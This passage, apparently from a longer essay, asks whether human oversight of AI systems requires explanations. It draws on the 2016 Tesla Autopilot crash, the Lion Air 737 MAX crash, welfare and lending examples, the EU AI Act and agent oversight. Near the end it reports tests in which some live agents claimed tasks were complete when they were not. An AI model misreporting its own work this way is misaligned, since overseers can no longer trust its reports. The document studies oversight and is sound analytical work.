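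Other tradeoffs come up one person at a time, and people differ in what they would choose. For example, patients with depression differ in which side effects they would accept from a drug. An opaque system that recommends a single drug has already weighed relief against side effects in a way the patient cannot see. An explanation could help her, but so could a system that predicts the chance of relief and of each side effect for every drug, then lets her and her doctor weigh them. She would see the whole tradeoff even if an opaque model made the predictions, and she would need evidence only that they were accurate.

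That design does not work in every case. Kidneys are scarce, so one patient's gain is another's loss. Tom therefore cannot be left to weigh the considerations for himself, and a public body has to set the weights beforehand and defend them to everyone in the queue. A refused borrower has nothing to weigh, so she still needs to be given reasons.

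## Why unforeseen situations are said to need an informed human

The oversight claim concerns a running system in a situation that nobody planned for. Four steps lead towards it.

1. Nobody can list in advance all the ways in which a complex system can fail.
2. Someone must therefore recognise and handle failures while the system runs.
3. Nobody can rely on the system to hand over control by itself when it reaches its limits.
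4. Whoever intervenes must have access to what the system is doing and why.

The oversight claim adds that this access must take the form of an explanation. People can accept all four steps and still reject that addition.

### Why nobody can list the failures

Engineers make most machines safe by imagining what could happen to them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), give the example of a nuclear reactor, whose designers imagine valves failing and cores heating up, then make sure that none of these events causes a catastrophe. A toaster's designer plans for bread, but nothing inside the toaster represents its purpose, so if someone puts cloth in it, the cloth may catch fire.

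The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could not use this method. To know each move beforehand, they would have had to store a move for every position, and there are far too many positions. Even with unlimited storage, they would have stored the moves they themselves thought good, so the program could not have played better than they did, and none of them could have beaten Kasparov. They had to give up predicting the program's moves in order to make it a stronger player than they were.

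Deep Blue chose moves by calculating their consequences, so its programmers had good reason to expect that it would steer the game towards a win, even though they could not predict each move. Bostrom and Yudkowsky apply this to a future AI that works across many fields, including in situations that no human has yet met. Its makers could not check its behaviour in every setting, so they would have to verify what it is trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this is an awkward position, like that of an engineer who promises that an aeroplane is very safe but has no idea whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. They think inspecting the design might confirm that the system searches for ethical solutions, but not which solution it will find.

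The argument needs some care when applied to present systems. Deep Blue surprised its makers even though they had written its rules for searching and scoring positions, so a system can be unpredictable without being opaque. Its aim was also exact, because the rules of chess define winning. A bank that wants to lend fairly has no such exact definition of fairness, which is the incompleteness that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe. Developers can't list all the ways a lending model could fail because the world can change in more ways than they can think of, not because the model outwits anyone.

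AI agents combine both difficulties. An agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps and chooses its own actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. An agent that picked one of ten actions at each of twenty steps could take 10²⁰ different routes. Most organisations that deploy agents lack the resources to test more than a small part of these routes. The failures include deleted files and unauthorised payments.

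However, people can sometimes rule out a failure without listing the ways it could happen. An agent with no access to a bank account cannot make a payment, whichever of the 10²⁰ routes it takes. Step 1 is true of the routes to failure, but designers can still limit the harm that results.

### Whether anyone has to watch

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people must assess what an agent does while it runs. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, argues more generally in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that live operation is the critical time for oversight, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. Reviewing a sample of decisions later is cheaper, but the harm may already have happened, and reviewers may never see the cases outside the sample.

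How much this matters depends on whether people can undo the harm. A bank that wrongly refuses borrowers after a flood can reopen their applications a month later, though the delay does them some harm, but nobody can undo a fatal car crash. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers follow a system's performance over days or weeks and retrain or redesign it. Systemic oversight may be enough for the bank.

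Some failures happen too fast for anyone to handle. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) points out that a fault in some nuclear reactors can develop within seconds. Only a reliable automatic response can handle such a fault. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she writes, they should not build the plant.

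Bainbridge also doubts that people can watch for rare faults. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to watch for these faults. But an alarm detects only the conditions someone set it to detect, and Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm itself fails.

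Agents pose a different problem for step 2. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, answering some and declining others. If she has to approve every reply, the agent is of little use to her. If she looks only at overall patterns, she may miss a single reply that tells a journalist about unpublished work. Step 2 is therefore most convincing for failures that are slow enough for a person to catch and too harmful to leave for later.

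### Two false assumptions about handing over

The EDPS warns against two assumptions that lead organisations to expect a system to stop and alert its overseer whenever it encounters something new. Such alerts would make the overseer's job much easier.

One assumption is that the system will operate only in the conditions its designers planned for. Car makers can reasonably design for climates in which people can live, but a self-driving car may depend on road markings that are worn, missing or tampered with. In 2016 a Tesla in autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal.

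The other is that the system will pass unusual cases to a person. Many systems have no reliable measure of their own limits. Even when a system computes that its answer is highly uncertain, it defers to a person only if its developers have built a mechanism for that. The EDPS cites a symptom checker made by the company Babylon Health, which patients of a British National Health Service practice could use instead of waiting for a doctor. According to the EDPS, a regulator's report in 2018 described cases in which the checker failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. When such a checker classes a heart attack as something minor, nothing in that result triggers an urgent referral.

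*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but it did so by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It would therefore classify a husky in the snow as an ordinary wolf. People would want to review that picture, but a program that checks for snow would not detect anything unusual in it.

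Better design can help. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, mention conformal prediction, a method in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. On some tasks, people were more accurate when choosing from the proposed set than without it. But the 95 per cent applies only while new cases resemble those used to calibrate the method. After a flood, the bank's applicants no longer do, and the system might act on a single wrong answer. Automatic handover is therefore least dependable in unforeseen situations, which are the ones where human oversight is said to be needed.

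### What an overseer needs

A person needs more than to be present to intervene. Sterz and colleagues start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, but someone who oversees a tool that ranks university applicants may need only the authority to overrule it. A broken stop button gives her no causal power.
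- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risks, with proper regard for everyone affected. A racist overseer of university admissions could use the same authority to mark down applicants of colour.

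In their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible. So a company cannot make an employee responsible for a system's failures just by appointing her to watch it; she must also be able to know when something is wrong.

Suppose the bank's overseer sees only that refusals have risen since the flood. She can suspend the lending model with one click, is rested, has the whole afternoon and wants honest borrowers to get their loans. She has the power, the self-control and the right intentions, but she can only guess whether to suspend the model. If it is misreading the skipped payments, she should suspend it. If the flood has cost many applicants their jobs, suspending it could mean lending to people who will default and end up deeper in debt. Once she learns that the skipped payments are causing the refusals, she knows that she should suspend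 the model.

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 are a real example. Software that adjusted the stabiliser sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and the EDPS says that pilots hesitated or struggled to override it because of limited transparency and inadequate training. The EDPS also blames the way Boeing divided the work between pilots and software, so missing knowledge was only part of the cause.

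How much an overseer needs to know depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the system is failing, H the harm if she wrongly leaves it alone, and C the cost if she wrongly steps in. On average it is better to step in when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C/(C + H)

If an injury to a factory worker is 999 times as bad as needlessly stopping the robot, the overseer should stop it as soon as the probability of an injury exceeds 0.1 per cent, so a vague alarm is enough. If wrongly refusing a loan is about as bad as wrongly granting one, the threshold is about 50 per cent, and she needs information that distinguishes loans that should be granted from those that should be refused. Step 4 therefore requires very little knowledge when stopping does little harm. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much knowledge is "sufficient" because the amount needed varies by setting.

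They treat explainability as one way to improve an overseer's knowledge, along with training, expertise in the field and clearer displays. The EDPS even lists the belief that explainable AI improves oversight as a flawed assumption. It warns that explanation tools usually clarify routine decisions and may not show that a case is beyond what the system can handle. It still recommends that systems be explainable, and sees clear advantages in inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

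### Tracking and tracing

The debate about autonomous weapons produced a related standard, "meaningful human control". Many governments and campaigners demand it, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven found that nobody had said in detail what it meant. They agree with earlier writers that someone who reflexively presses a button whenever a light goes on is in the loop but lacks meaningful control. They propose two necessary conditions for such control.

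Tracking requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which it matters what someone would believe if the facts were different. The system would have to register whether there were children near a military target, and its actions would have to change as the commander's reasons changed. The husky classifier gives the right answers but fails this test, because a change of background would change them. A system can track the reasons of its operator, its designers or lawmakers. Those reasons may be bad, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can do wrong.

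Tracing is a requirement about responsibility. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians, quotes a version of this requirement in which a system's actions must be traceable to "a proper moral understanding" in someone who designs or interacts with it. Baum and colleagues describe this person as someone who understands what the system can do and is in a position to answer for it. The decision that makes this person responsible may have come earlier. A drunk driver, for example, can be responsible for a crash he was in no state to prevent, because he chose to drink. Similarly, a pilot may be responsible when cockpit systems prevent him from doing his duty if he neglected to check beforehand whether they would.

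Tracing is the only one of these conditions that requires anyone to understand the system. Tracking depends on what the system would do, so testers could in principle establish it by varying the circumstances and recording the results. In practice, they would have to try many circumstances, including ones nobody has thought of, which is impossible according to step 1. Seeing that the classifier relies on snow would make those tests unnecessary. Understanding the system therefore provides useful evidence about tracking, even though the definition doesn't require it.

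Tracing requires understanding, but the person who understands may be a designer who is absent when the system fails. Someone will then be answerable for the outcome, but perhaps nobody present will know what to do. Step 4 is about the person who intervenes, so meaningful human control only partly supports it. The epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require supports it better.

### The operator who no longer practises

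Even if all four steps are correct, automation may stop people from becoming the overseers those steps require. Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator only watches for most of a shift, so his skills fade from lack of practice. When a fault occurs, he must take over a process in an abnormal state, which takes more skill than usual. He may make the process swing above and below its new target level, which an experienced operator would reach smoothly. He may then find it hard to tell whether the fault or his own corrections are causing the swings.

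The operator also lacks a sense of what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once has only minimal information to act on.

Bainbridge saw a more serious problem with asking operators to check a computer's decisions. A company installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure those decisions are good. The operator cannot repeat the calculations at the computer's speed, so he can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, using the same judgement the company thought inadequate. She called this "an impossible task". If a person must monitor the details, she argued, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even when other methods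 are technically more efficient. Advocates of inherently interpretable models later made a similar case.

Calling oversight "impossible" is too strong when the overseer has information that the system lacks. The bank's overseer may be much worse than the model at predicting defaults but still know that the government has allowed people to skip payments. Oversight is hardest when she has only the model's data and is less able to use them.

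Recent writers have applied Bainbridge's argument to AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and may lose the feel for a strategic omission. On this view, oversight can weaken as systems improve, because people hand over more of the work that kept them competent. Mitchell and colleagues add that users who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention, and that people who learn a task with an agent's help may never acquire the skill to check the agent's work. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), he concluded that people largely cannot do what these policies require, and that the policies can make flawed systems seem legitimate.

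If practice keeps overseers competent, organisations can provide it. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or train on simulators where that is impractical. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating overseers and building pauses into an agent's work. The EDPS describes software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images and immediately tells security screeners whether they caught them. Bainbridge noted that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Her objection does not refute step 4 but adds a condition, since information about a system helps only people who still have the skill to use it.

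### Systems that stop by themselves

A more radical answer is to remove the need for human judgement while the system runs. Designers could confine a system to conditions in which they have tested it, or make it stop safely whenever it leaves them. Bainbridge considered automatic shutdown the straightforward solution where stopping is simple and cheap. The EDPS also wants guardrails that halt a system outside its intended use, because it is not enough for operators to know the system's limits.

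Operating limits work well when instruments can measure them. A delivery robot can stop at the edge of its mapped area, and nobody needs to know why it went there. Limits work badly when staying within them depends on recognising the thing the system fails to recognise. A rule that kept the Tesla's software off roads with crossing traffic would probably have prevented the 2016 crash, but somebody would have had to think of the rule beforehand.

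Stopping may also be harmful. An aircraft in the air has to keep flying. When a welfare office's software halts because an applicant's income records conflict, it avoids a bad automatic decision, but the applicant still needs the money. An official then has to decide the unusual case that called for oversight.

Baum and colleagues prefer to do much of the judging before and after the agent's work. Their research leader would set rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance. Her agent might decline minor invitations by itself but have to ask her about anything that involves unpublished work. Afterwards she would inspect its logs and improve the rules. She would not have to monitor the agent constantly, although they still want live intervention when an escalation condition calls for it. Each condition applies only to the situations its wording covers, so she still faces step 1. When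 she reads the logs, she also has to work out why the agent acted as it did, though with more time.

Aircraft collision avoidance software shows how hard it is to eliminate the human role completely. Doshi-Velez and Kim treat it as so well validated that it needs no explanation, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that pilots defer to it by default in split-second emergencies. But pilots can override it, and under the rules they should in some situations, such as when the other pilot is obviously overriding his own system. To recognise that situation, a pilot has to know what the other aircraft is doing, but not how the software calculated its instruction.

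## What an overseer needs to know in order to intervene

The case of collision avoidance shows that defenders of the oversight claim must establish that overseers need an explanation of what the system did, not only that they need to be well informed. Other information about a system is also useful, and people can take in most of it faster.

### Five kinds of knowledge

After the flood, the bank's overseer could know any of the following about the lending model.

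| Kind of knowledge | Example | What she can do with it | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known limits | "Nobody has tested the model on payment holidays" | Keep the model away from such cases | Training beforehand, then almost none |
| Current state | "The model is now refusing applicants automatically" | Notice that it is acting, and stop it | A glance |
| Confidence | "This estimate could be wrong by 20 points" | Check the doubtful cases first | A glance |
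| Novelty warning | "Few past applicants resemble this one" | Set the output aside and decide the case herself | A glance, then as long as the case takes |
| Reasons for the output | "Three missed payments caused this refusal" | Compare the reasons with facts the model lacks | Minutes or longer |

An image classifier can report high confidence in a label even when the picture is unlike its training photographs. Many classifiers compute a score for each label and convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two labels that score a and b, the first gets a share of 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). If a photograph scores 6 for "wolf" and 1 for "husky", the classifier reports a wolf with 99.3 per cent confidence. A photograph of a toaster could also score 6 and 1, and it would get the same percentage because the formula only compares the two labels with each other. Developers need a separate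 program to check whether a picture resembles the training photographs.

Even a good novelty warning might not go off after the flood, because each applicant from the flooded region resembles the many borrowers in the bank's records who missed three payments in a row, most of whom went on to default. The flood changed what a missed payment indicates about a borrower, and the model has no data about that change. A monitor that compares whole regions might react if the share of borrowers with three missed payments jumped from 2 to 60 per cent. The overseer would then know that something had happened in the region, but not how it was affecting the model's decisions. To understand that, she would need to know that the model was basing its decisions on the three missed payments.

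Reasons also take an overseer the longest to use, because she has to read them and judge whether they are good. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check a language model's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through the answers one by one, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred approaches such as learning the model's strengths and weaknesses, so they knew where to look for undeserved points, or concentrating on borderline grades. Those approaches depend mostly on known limits and signs of doubt. Participants also asked for insight into how the model reached its decisions, but this doesn't show that it would have helped them find more errors.

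Gaube and colleagues, whose framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, write that transparency, explainability and the communication of uncertainty "may be prerequisites for effective oversight". They also distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to succeed. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person finds inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person corrects wrong outputs and accepts right ones so well that person and system together can outperform either alone. A person can take over without knowing why the system failed, as long as she understands the situation. Knowing the system's reasons is more likely to matter when she has to tell a wrong output from a right one.

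### Seconds to react on a Florida highway

In a fatal 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot software switched on drove into the side of a truck that had turned across the highway. The official investigations point to the software's design as the reason it failed to detect the white truck, while the EDPS links the failure to the bright sky behind the truck. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the US transport accident investigators at the NTSB, concludes that the software was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path. *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), a defect inquiry by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that the camera system classified vehicles using a large set of pictures of their rear ends, and that the radar was meant to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction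 as the car. NHTSA also asked a dozen car makers about their automatic brakes, and none said it had designed them for crossing traffic.

The driver would have had time to read a sentence or two of explanation on the display. The NTSB calculated that he had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck and respond, and NHTSA put the figure at seven seconds or more. At 74 miles an hour on a dry road, the car would have needed roughly 70 metres to stop under hard braking, a distance it covered in about two seconds. If the driver took a second and a half to react, he had to recognise the danger about three and a half seconds before the impact. That left him between three and a half and seven seconds to read.

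Reading an explanation would have required the driver to look away from the road, where he could have seen the truck himself. Nothing would have triggered a message either, because, according to the NTSB, the car's data contained no sign that it had detected the truck or any other object. A post-hoc explanation describes an output, and the output here was to continue at the speed the driver had set about two minutes earlier. A program that explained this output would have had to do so continuously, on every empty stretch of road, and no driver would have kept reading.

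Confidence scores or a novelty warning might have helped if the software had registered the truck as strange, but it recorded nothing. A blue steering wheel on the display showed the driver that Autopilot was steering, but not whether it could detect a truck from the side.

The most useful knowledge was already in the owner's manual, which stated that the steering function was for highways with entry and exit ramps. Following that rule would have kept Autopilot off the road near Williston, which had ordinary junctions, but Tesla gave it only as advice. The software could determine the type of road from its map data, yet it let drivers switch Autopilot on wherever it found lane markings. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention, and that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver stop paying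 attention for long periods. Above 45 miles an hour, between one and five minutes could pass before the display showed a warning to hold the wheel. At 74 miles an hour, the car travels more than six miles in five minutes. The investigators recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

An explanation could still have been useful before the trip. The car was known not to brake for vehicles crossing its path, which is the reason for the rule about roads. A driver who knew this might have taken the rule more seriously than a general instruction to stay alert. The crash is therefore evidence for teaching drivers how a system generally behaves, and against relying on explanations of single outputs when a person has only seconds to act.

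### What nobody told the Lion Air pilots

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea about 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. The aircraft had a software function called MCAS that could push its nose down.

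MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and on this flight the sensor gave false readings. According to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, the head of the Indonesian investigation said that the flight manual and the crew's training contained no information about MCAS. The EDPS describes pilots hesitating to override MCAS, which implies that they knew about it. On this flight, at least, the missing information was a more basic problem than hesitation.

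The pilots had to know that MCAS existed before they could use any of the five kinds of knowledge about it. An "MCAS active" light would have meant little to a crew who had never heard of MCAS. They also needed to know what to do. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports that, according to the investigators' summary, nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly when the automated flight controls malfunctioned.

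A signal that MCAS was acting would have been valuable to a crew with that training, since they would have known what was moving the nose and how to respond. Adding a short reason, such as "One sensor reports that the nose is too high", might have helped further, because pilots could compare it with their other instruments and conclude that the software was wrong. A warning that the sensor disagreed with other instruments would have told them almost as much without explaining MCAS. Either message would also have been another demand on their attention. According to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, the investigators' slides listed alerts and distractions in the cockpit among the factors in the crash, along with deficiencies in the crew's communication and manual flying.

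Unlike a neural network, MCAS followed rules that engineers had written down, and Boeing could have explained it to pilots in a paragraph. The pilots lacked an explanation because nobody gave them one, so the case supports disclosure and training more than readable models. The chief investigator also named nine causes of the accident, and said that it might not have happened if any one of them had been absent. The Indonesian findings cover only the first of the two 737 MAX crashes, and the pilots in the second may have lacked something else.

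### A welfare claim with contradictory records

An official who reviews a welfare claim with conflicting income records may have an hour or more for the review. The EDPS recommends that the system alert a person to such cases, and that automated systems in general provide a confidence score and a clear rationale.

Suppose benefits go to people who earn less than €900 a month. A claimant declares she currently earns nothing, but the tax office has recorded €12,000 for the year. The software divides this by twelve, gets €1,000 a month and rejects her claim. In fact, she earned €2,000 a month for six months and then lost her job.

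Most of the five kinds of knowledge would not reveal the mistake to the official. The current state shows only that the software has refused the claim. The software's confidence would be high, because both records are complete and the division is correct. A novelty warning probably wouldn't appear either, since plenty of people earn €12,000 a year. A list of known limits would help only if someone had already noticed the problem with irregular earnings and included it. The reason, "average income of €1,000 a month exceeds the limit", shows the official what to check. He asks for her payslips and finds that the average does not match her income in any month.

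He could also have ignored the software's answer, asked for the payslips and decided the claim himself. That would be fair to this claimant and would require no explanation from the software. But if officials do this for every refusal, the office saves little by using the software, and if they do it only for refusals that look odd, they need a way to recognise them. Knowing the reason for this refusal also lets the office see that everyone who worked for only part of the year may have received the same wrong answer.

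Officials can't make use of an explanation if they have no time or incentive to consider it. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and often sent debt notices where the two differed. According to the EDPS, the staff who were supposed to check these notices could in theory have understood and overridden them, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded the number of notices issued. In Poland, employment advisers could overrule an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, but the way the system presented its results made it hard to judge whether a category suited the person. A clearer explanation would have solved that problem, but not the heavy workloads that discouraged advisers from overruling the algorithm or the bans that some managers imposed on doing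 so.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that score people's credit or decide on their benefits. Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Its fourth paragraph lists what an overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

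| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Knowledge this requires |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Known limits and current state; a novelty warning would help |
| (b) | Stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output | None of the five, since it concerns her own habits |
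| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Confidence, and possibly reasons |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Enough to judge the case; the clause does not say what kind |
| (e) | Intervene or stop the system safely | Current state, and how to stop it |

None of these clauses uses the word "explanation". Clause (c) comes closest, requiring that an overseer can "correctly interpret" the output, taking into account, "for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". On a narrow reading, interpreting an output means knowing what it stands for. The bank's overseer interprets a score of 0.2 correctly if she knows it means a 20 per cent chance of default within two years, even if she has no idea why this applicant received it. The words "for example" and "available" fit that reading, because under this wording providers must consider existing tools but don't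 have to supply any particular one.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover known limits, including the system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could create risks. They must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system lacks that ability could argue that it has nothing to describe. Article 86 lets people affected by certain high-risk decisions, such as refused applicants, ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the overseer has no equivalent right.

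A better argument for reading Article 14 as a duty to explain rests on its requirements that oversight be effective and that the measures match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of its use. If officials cannot find wrongful refusals of benefits without knowing the reasons for them, then a system that gives no reasons does not allow effective oversight, even though the Act never says so. Under this argument, the law requires explanations wherever they are necessary for effective oversight, so lawyers would need evidence about what helps overseers in each use.

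*Challenges of Human Oversight*, the Dagstuhl seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out that the Act specifies little about technical design. Providers therefore have the main responsibility for choosing suitable oversight measures, while deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. One question she listed as still open in 2025 was how technical standards could clarify these duties.

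Companies also have longer to prepare. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

### An agent that answers the mail

Lauber-Rönsberg also noted that oversight under Article 14 has to take place while the system is in use, which is hard to arrange for agents. Suppose the mail agent in the example from Baum and colleagues handles 40 messages an hour. If the research leader spends 30 seconds checking each one, the messages from an eight-hour day take her two hours and 40 minutes, and she might as well answer many of them herself.

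Baum and colleagues propose that she set rules for the agent beforehand, which they call a normative agenda. The agenda covers the purposes of the agent's work and which of them takes priority in a conflict. It also sets the limits of the agent's authority, for example that it may decline meetings but may not send contracts. For cases that no rule settles, it lists considerations such as her duty to mentor students. Finally, it specifies when the agent must stop and ask her, such as when the stakes are high, the uncertainty is great or the kind of request is unfamiliar.

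This agenda replaces several of the five kinds of knowledge with rules. The overseer doesn't have to remember the agent's known limits while it works if software blocks the actions the agent handles badly. Low confidence or an unfamiliar request triggers her review. Baum and colleagues argue that the arrangement is compatible with Article 14 because these triggers determine when she intervenes during use. But as already described, the triggers can miss cases, because an agent can be confidently wrong and an unusual request can look ordinary.

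The agent's reasons become important when she later inspects what it has done. Baum and colleagues describe a week in which each of the agent's refusals to schedule a meeting is sensible on its own, because the slot is full or the topic is minor, but the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision. She would reject that pattern if she saw it, but no single refusal reveals it. In another case, the agent forwards a confidential, unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each time with a good reason, until it has spread much further than she would allow.

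She can discover the first pattern without an explanation by counting, for example, that the agent declined 12 of 20 requests from students and 3 of 20 from everyone else. But to fix the problem, she has to know its cause, which is that students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already taken the free slots. Once she knows this, she can keep two hours a week free for students. If she wrongly concluded that the agent treated students as unimportant, she might give their requests a higher priority, which would change little because the slots would still be full.

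Baum and colleagues therefore require "inspectability". The agent's records must contain enough of the reasoning behind each action for the overseer to reconstruct how it relates to the agenda, and she must be able to combine the records of many actions to see patterns. She must also be able to read the result. A million correct justifications would not meet this requirement if only a machine could process them. Two further requirements support inspectability. She must be able to write the agenda as reasons that can have exceptions, and a change she makes after an inspection must reliably affect what the agent does next.

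Inspection works only if the recorded reasons are the ones that produced the actions. Baum and colleagues distinguish it from rationalising after the event on the premise that, in suitable systems, the reasons to which outputs respond can explain those outputs faithfully. An agent's own reasoning text may not meet that standard. They cite tests of live agents in which some reported a task as complete although the state of the computer system showed that it was not. Timestamps, calendar entries and lists of sent files are safer evidence, and in the students' case they would have been enough to find the cause.

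Control depends more on explanation than accountability does. Baum and colleagues argue that a student who lost her supervision is entitled to an answer from the research leader even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent weighed. The research leader can justify the agenda, admit that it had a gap or apologise. But unless the research leader knows what went wrong, she has little chance of preventing a repeat next week.

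They suggest that current agents do not meet their three requirements in any demanding sense. They conclude that if high-risk agents must meet these requirements to be overseen effectively, organisations should wait to deploy them until they do. This comes close to the strict form of the oversight claim. But they require a record that lets a person compare an agent's conduct with her rules. For some failures, a count of actions and a list of files would be enough for that, without any account of the agent's reasoning.

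## Whether proven reliability can replace explanation

Counting an agent's actions is one way to check it without knowing its reasons. Some critics would check most high-stakes systems without knowing their reasons, arguing that nobody needs an explanation of a system if testing shows that it works well enough. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow this for collision avoidance software. The critics extend it to systems that diagnose patients or calculate drug doses, for several different reasons.

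### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that proven reliability can replace explanation in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it helps. They relied on evidence that patients improved. London thinks such evidence is often better than the theories that might explain it. For example, surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on women with breast cancer on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

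A hospital that insists on explanations may harm patients. Suppose 500 people in a screening programme have a disease, and an opaque model finds 450 of them while an explainable one finds 425. Choosing the explainable model leaves 25 more people undiagnosed. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, summarises the argument that accuracy should come first because doctors have a duty to prevent harm and less accurate systems cause more of it.

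London, like Caruana, thinks the low-risk rating in the asthma case is right for predicting deaths under standard care but wrong for deciding who needs care. His answer is to have regulators approve a system for specific decisions, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions, and only after a trial has compared its effect on patients' health with that of current practice.

Such a trial would probably have exposed the asthma problem, but only by sending some asthmatics home with pneumonia. Reading the rule exposed it before anyone was at risk. The comparison with drugs is also weak because aspirin relieves pain in much the same way from one hospital to the next, whereas a model's accuracy can depend on how a particular hospital treats its patients and keeps its records. London accepts this and wants hospitals to continue auditing systems after introducing them, but an audit finds a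 failure only after it has affected some patients.

### What a system needs besides a good test score

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) base the objection on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say how the process works. For example, people were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone understood optics. Durán and Jongsma defend a version for computers, called computational reliabilism. In their example, medical staff are justified in believing that a chemotherapy dose calculated by a program is right because the program gives trustworthy results most of the time.

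This takes more than a good score on a test set. Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Verification and validation: developers compare the program's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis: researchers check whether a result reflects the core features of the model or is an artefact, for example of a bad simplification.
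- Track record: they look at how earlier implementations succeeded or failed.
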